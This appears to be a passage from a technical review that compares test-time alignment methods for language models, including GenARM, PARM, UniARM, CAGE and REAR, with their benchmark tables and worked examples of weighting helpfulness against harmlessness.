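The recovery figures in the two papers are not comparable either, because they start from different baselines. Burns and colleagues measured progress from the weak teacher's performance towards that of a strong model trained on correct labels. Xu and colleagues measured it from the strong model's performance before guidance, which is usually higher than the weak teacher's.

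With GenARM, a group that can afford to train only a 7B model can still give a 70B model much of the benefit of preference training. This result has little bearing on how to supervise models more capable than their overseers. Testing that would require labels from a judge weaker than the base model, preferably on tasks that are hard for the judge to assess.

Shen and colleagues argue that a small guide limits how well a large model can perform. They prove that as the exponent on the reward model's probabilities grows without limit, the combined distribution puts all its weight on the token that the reward model ranks first. The proof is sound, but nobody guides a model that strongly. At $\beta=1$, the base model's probabilities have the same exponent as the reward model's. The proof also applies to LLMdoctor, which likewise multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities. Yet Shen and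 colleagues report that a 7B LLMdoctor guide gave Tulu2-70B a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% against Tulu2-7B, about the same as the 70B DPO model's 82.0%.

Xu and colleagues used only 7B reward models, so their results don't show how small the guide can be. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from a different method, which repeatedly regenerates the end of a complete answer and uses a trajectory-level reward model to decide whether to keep the change. With either a 0.6B or an 8B reward model, the frozen Qwen2.5-14B reached 72.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On a writing benchmark, the 8B reward model led to a higher score, 4.21 against 3.68, so the size needed probably depends on the task.

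### Translation and long responses

The least favourable results for GenARM come from Wang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their method, TMPC. TMPC generates several full drafts, keeps the segments that a reward model scores highest and has the language model rewrite the whole text around them. All the methods in the table below use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their base model.

One task was to translate passages of Chinese fiction, up to 1,024 tokens long, into English, Russian and German. For training data, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o each translate 2,000 passages per language, then used an automatic quality metric to pick the best and worst version of each passage as the preferred and rejected responses. They trained both GenARM's reward model and the DPO model on these pairs. For the final scores, they used a different metric, which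 first matches sentences in the translation with those in the source. The table gives the quality score (higher is better), then the share of unmatched sentences, which usually indicate omitted or invented text.

| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 84.4 (10.5%) | 86.3 (4.2%) | 89.0 (4.4%) |
| GenARM | 61.2 (34.7%) | 55.7 (39.5%) | 61.0 (34.6%) |
| ARGS | 64.0 (31.5%) | 43.0 (33.0%) | 52.0 (40.0%) |
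| DPO | 90.2 (1.3%) | 82.2 (6.6%) | 93.5 (0.0%) |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 (3.6%) | 84.9 (3.9%) | 82.7 (10.8%) |
| TMPC | 94.6 (0.0%) | 91.5 (1.2%) | 91.7 (2.4%) |

GenARM made the translations much worse than no guidance, and more than a third of the sentences had no counterpart. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over long outputs, since a token-level method can't revise a bad choice and every later token has to follow from it. The collapse of ARGS, which also works token by token, fits this explanation. But the DPO model also writes one token at a time without revising, and it did well in English and German after training on the same pairs. So the problem seems to be the guidance signal, made worse by length. GenARM also handled the long answers of AlpacaEval 2, although chat answers, unlike translations, can leave things out without penalty.

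The settings may partly explain this. The description of the GenARM run gives neither $\beta$ nor $\beta_r$, and $\beta_r$ matters more for long texts because it multiplies a sum over all tokens. Suppose the preferred response averages 0.1 more log probability per token than the rejected one. With $\beta_r=0.05$, the scaled margin is 0.64 for responses of 128 tokens and 5 for responses of 1,000 tokens. At a margin of 5 the loss is below 0.01, so further training on the pair barely changes the model. Xu and colleagues used values of $\beta_r$ between 0.01 and 0.5 across their own experiments.

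The training data may also have been a poor fit for GenARM. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 pairs across all three languages, while HH-RLHF has about 112,000. GPT-4o wrote the preferred translation in 63% of the English pairs and about 91% of the Russian and German ones. Razin and colleagues found that log-probability rewards depend heavily on surface wording, so a reward model trained on these pairs may have learned to favour GPT-4o's phrasing, which the Llama base model seldom produces.

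Wang and colleagues also tested long chat responses, training on the 6,000 HH-RLHF examples with the longest preferred answers and testing on 1,024 prompts chosen in the same way. TMPC reached an average reward of 4.60. Even its lowest score across the buffer and segment sizes tested, 4.48, was higher than that of every other test-time method, including GenARM. This measure favours TMPC, because TMPC selects its segments with the same reward model that graded the responses, whereas GenARM had to train its own. GPT-4 also judged some of the long responses, but it compared TMPC only with DPO and best-of-20.

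## Balancing helpfulness, harmlessness and other preferences

In the tests so far, each pair of responses had a single label for the better one, so the labels fixed the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM can also let the user set this trade-off. Xu and colleagues train a separate autoregressive reward model for each preference, and the user gives each preference a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights form a preference vector, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.

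The reward is now the weighted sum of the separate rewards. Since each of these is a log probability, the decoding rule for a single preference gains one factor per reward model:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta}.$$

Suppose that $\beta=1$ and a response can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the helpfulness reward model 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmlessness reward model 0.1 and 0.9. With all the weight on helpfulness, multiplying the base and helpfulness probabilities gives 0.48 and 0.08, so "Sure" has a probability of 86% after normalization. With all the weight on harmlessness, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, and the probability of "Sure" drops to 14%. With weights of 0.5 each, the product is the base probability times the square roots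 of the two reward models' probabilities. Both products are about 0.17, so each word has a probability of 50%.

### The original test

Xu and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset that labels both the more helpful and the safer response in each pair. They trained two reward models from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and used them to guide Alpaca-7B itself on 500 prompts. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the unguided model, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The two measures conflict by design on dangerous prompts, because they told GPT-4 to ignore any harm when judging helpfulness. A useful answer to a criminal request would therefore beat a refusal on that measure.

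Each preference vector yields one pair of win rates. The Pareto front is the set of results that nobody can improve on one preference without losing on the other. Xu and colleagues compared GenARM's front with those of two methods that train the language model:

- Rewarded Soups, by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, trains one model per preference (here with DPO) and averages their weights in proportion to the preference vector.
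- Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains the model on a weighted sum of rewards, which takes a new training run for every preference vector.

GenARM's front was better than Rewarded Soups' and comparable to reinforcement learning's. Xu and colleagues plot the fronts without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how much better GenARM's was than Rewarded Soups'.

The GenARM paper gives one example, in which a user asks for help posting tweets that look like the president's. A DPO model trained only on helpfulness suggested using the president's profile photo, and one trained only on harmlessness refused. GenARM, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

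The two 7B reward models also guided a quantized Alpaca-65B toward both preferences. Xu and colleagues tested no rival method at this size because they lacked the resources to train a 65B model.

### Why equal weights have no fixed meaning

The effect of a weight depends on how strongly the reward model's probabilities reflect its preference, which depends on training. Xu and colleagues set $\beta_r$, the constant that scales rewards in the training loss, to 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. With perfect training, the log probabilities would equal the reward divided by $\beta_r$, so a weight of 1 would multiply the helpfulness reward by 2 and the harmlessness reward by 100.

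Real training probably stops well short of that limit. In fact, the range of weights that Xu and colleagues chose suggests that harmlessness needed extra weight. They kept

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{helpful}}}{\beta}+0.2\,\frac{\alpha_{\text{harmless}}}{\beta}=1,$$

so the harmlessness coefficient ran from 5 to 0 as the helpfulness coefficient ran from 0 to 1. The coefficients are equal at 0.83 each, but halfway along the range they are 0.5 for helpfulness and 2.5 for harmlessness. Either point could pass for "equal weights".

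The total exponent also rises along this range, from 1 at the helpful end to 5 at the harmless end, so the output becomes less random as harmlessness gains weight. In the two-word example, a harmlessness coefficient of 5 would cut the probability of "Sure" from 14% to about 1 in 39,000. Anyone offering such weights to users first has to calibrate them for the particular reward models.

### PARM: one reward model for every preference

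Lin, Jiang and colleagues, including Xu, made two criticisms of this design in *PARM* (ICML 2025). Reward models trained separately may conflict when GenARM combines them, so the output may not match the requested weights. Generation also takes more compute as the number of reward models grows.

For complete responses, multiplying separately trained reward models gives exactly the distribution for the weighted sum of their rewards, so the criticism about conflict doesn't apply to the target distribution. Any harm from separate training must come from imperfect reward models or from the token-by-token approximation.

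PARM uses a single autoregressive reward model whose weights depend on the preference vector $\alpha$. It builds on LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a frozen weight matrix $\theta_0$. PARM inserts small square matrices between them:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_0+s\,\big[B_1W_1A_1+B_2W_2(\alpha)A_2\big].$$

Here $s$ is a constant. The term with $W_1$ is the same for all users, while a linear layer computes the entries of $W_2$ from the preference vector. In the main experiments $W_1$ and $W_2$ are 4 × 4 matrices, so a few numbers can steer a model with billions of parameters. Each training step draws a random preference vector, computes GenARM's loss separately on the labels for each preference, and minimizes the weighted sum of these losses. During generation, PARM guides the base model just as a single GenARM reward model would.

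Joint training also changes how the weights work. Suppose people judging helpfulness prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and people judging harmlessness prefer it 1% of the time. With perfect training, equal weights and the same $\beta_r$ for both reward models, GenARM averages the two rewards, which corresponds to preferring A 11% of the time. PARM's loss instead averages the two percentages, giving 30.5%. Strong opposition to a response on one criterion therefore counts for less in PARM.

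GenARM keeps one practical advantage, since adding a preference takes only one more reward model. PARM would need joint training again.

### Measuring the trade-offs

Lin and colleagues tested 11 preference vectors, ranging from all the weight on harmlessness to all the weight on helpfulness. Two public reward models scored the responses, giving each vector an average helpfulness score and an average harmlessness score.

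Hypervolume is the area these results cover, measured from a fixed reference point with poor scores on both preferences. It grows when the responses improve or span a wider range of trade-offs, but it doesn't depend on which preference vector produced which result.

The mean inner product multiplies each average score by its requested weight, adds the products and averages these sums over all the preference vectors. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and scores of 4 and −2, the sum is 2.2. The metric is only a rough measure of how well the output follows the weights, because higher scores at every setting raise it too. A preference with a wider range of scores also affects it more. In one example from *UniARM*, moving all the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness lowered the helpfulness score by 13 points and raised the harmlessness score by 42.

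The comparison included MOD, a method by Ruizhe Shi and colleagues that trains one model per preference and combines the models' next-token scores during generation. Its weak-to-strong variant uses small DPO models to guide a large frozen one. In the table, HV stands for hypervolume and MIP for mean inner product.

| Method | HV, 7B base | MIP, 7B base | HV, 65B base | MIP, 65B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
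| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | – | – |
| MOD (weak-to-strong variant at 65B) | 90.0 | 2.15 | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 121.7 | 3.46 |

PARM had the highest hypervolume and mean inner product at both model sizes. Rewarded Soups and MOD had lower hypervolumes than GenARM but followed the requested weights better, judging by their higher mean inner products.

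Poorly calibrated weights would explain GenARM's combination of a high hypervolume and a low mean inner product, since good trade-offs would be available but at the wrong settings. Lin and colleagues trained both GenARM reward models with $\beta_r=0.01$ and used weights that add up to 1, so the harmlessness coefficient never exceeded 1, whereas Xu and colleagues used values up to 5. Rescaling the weights might have improved the match between the requested preferences and the results without retraining. Lin and colleagues also trained PARM for two epochs but GenARM's reward models for one.

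A second test used three preferences: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Reward models with 1.1 billion parameters guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The times are for generating 512 tokens on one NVIDIA A40 card.

| Method | HV | MIP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD, weak-to-strong variant | 42.9 | 0.92 | 59.0 s |
| GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 | 48.4 s |
| PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 | 39.0 s |

PARM nearly doubled GenARM's hypervolume. It was also faster, but by less than Lin and colleagues suggest when they describe it as $k$ times faster for $k$ preferences. GenARM ran three reward models instead of one but took only 24% longer, because the 7B base model accounts for most of the computation. The difference is larger when the reward models are closer in size to the base model. *UniARM* reports that with 7B reward models guiding a 13B model on three preferences, GenARM takes 18.6 seconds for 128 tokens and PARM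 takes 8.7.

### UniARM and the second test of GenARM

UniARM, from February 2026, changes how the preference vector enters the reward model. According to the paper, PARM's shared and preference-specific parts can each pick up features that belong in the other, which makes control over the preferences less precise. UniARM uses one set of added weights to extract features for all preferences, then multiplies each feature by one number and adds another. It computes both numbers from a weighted mix of short text descriptions of the preferences.

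With Alpaca-7B as the base model, UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129.2 and a mean inner product of 3.58, compared with 109.0 and 2.75 for PARM in the same experiment. With Alpaca-65B, UniARM reached 131.8 and 3.76, compared with 120.9 and 3.52 for PARM.

Part of the gain comes from an additional training loss. It uses an overall label for each pair of responses, based on reward models' scores weighted by the preference vector. If the same reward models are also used for the test, the loss trains UniARM towards the measure used to evaluate it. Without this loss, UniARM still scored 123.5 and 3.23, keeping most of its lead over PARM.

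The paper's new run of GenARM gave a mean inner product of 1.78, more than twice the 0.80 that Lin and colleagues found. The two set-ups are nearly the same. Both use Alpaca-7B, the same dataset with the same split sizes, one epoch of training, $\beta_r=0.01$, $\beta=1$, and the same learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank. One clear difference is the maximum response length, 512 tokens in *UniARM* and 1,024 in *PARM*. *UniARM* also describes labelling the training pairs with reward models, though it notes that the dataset already has labels.

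The length limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It applied to every method, yet the mean inner products of Rewarded Soups, MOD and PARM rose by only 0.16 to 0.21. GenARM's result with the 65B base model rose by 0.18, from 1.81 to 1.99. That is also evidence against a large difference in the reward models, which both papers trained at 7B and then used to guide the larger model. The low figure may instead come from something particular to Lin and colleagues' 7B run, such as an unreported generation setting or chance variation. In the newer results, GenARM follows the weights slightly better than Rewarded Soups (1.61) but worse than MOD (2.36).

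### Bargaining between reward models, or doing without them

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, keep GenARM's separate reward models but combine them differently. Their method, CAGE, borrows a model from economics in which several parties offer incentives to one agent. Each preference $j$ is a party, the base model is the agent, and the 50 likeliest next tokens are the options. The token probabilities are

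$$\pi(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j b_j(y_t)\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the incentive that preference $j$ offers for a token. The offer can't exceed the token's weighted reward, and each party's payoff is the expected weighted reward minus the expected offer. A party can therefore gain by offering less for a token that the others already support, whereas GenARM always adds the full weighted scores. CAGE recalculates the offers at every token until they settle, which adds an optimization problem to the cost of running all the models.

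On the helpfulness and harmlessness test, Chen and colleagues report these results:

| Method | HV, 7B base | MIP, 7B base | HV, 65B base | MIP, 65B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.1 | 0.513 | – | – |
| GenARM | 110.7 | 0.506 | 262.2 | 0.722 |
| PARM | 102.6 | 0.502 | 222.0 | 0.657 |
| CAGE | 261.3 | 0.795 | 356.3 | 0.828 |

The mean inner products seem to be on a different scale from those in the earlier papers, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. CAGE's hypervolume at 7B is 2.4 times GenARM's, a 136% increase, although Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as more than 200%. Some of the increase may come from stronger guidance, since they set $\tau$, which plays the role of $\beta$, to 0.1 for CAGE and ran GenARM at the equivalent of $\beta=1$. On three preferences, with 1.1B reward models and a 7B base model, CAGE's hypervolume was only slightly higher,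 at 7.26 compared with 7.17 for GenARM.

GenARM beat PARM at both sizes in Chen and colleagues' tests, whereas Lin and colleagues and *UniARM* found the reverse. Chen and colleagues always picked the most probable token and tested a narrower range of preference vectors, and either choice could affect the ranking. PARM's advantage over separate reward models therefore looks less certain than its own paper suggests.

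Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, do without trained reward models altogether. The user describes a preference in words, such as a dislike of games, and the base model generates several responses. REAR ranks them by how probable the base model finds each one with and without the description $p$ in the prompt. Apart from an optional discount on later tokens, the score is

$$S(y)=(1-\lambda)\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x,p).$$

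At $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary log probability given the full prompt. Larger values favour responses that the description makes more probable. Zhang and colleagues use $\lambda=20$ by default. On a test of following explicitly stated preferences, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.0 with greedy decoding, 74.1 when REAR chose among 16 responses, and 77.7 when REAR guided a tree search.

The main experiments on REAR don't include GenARM. REAR can take up a new preference without any training data, provided that the base model understands the description of the preference and writes at least one response that fits it. But $\lambda$ only sets how much the description as a whole counts, so users can't give helpfulness and harmlessness separate numerical weights, as they can with GenARM.
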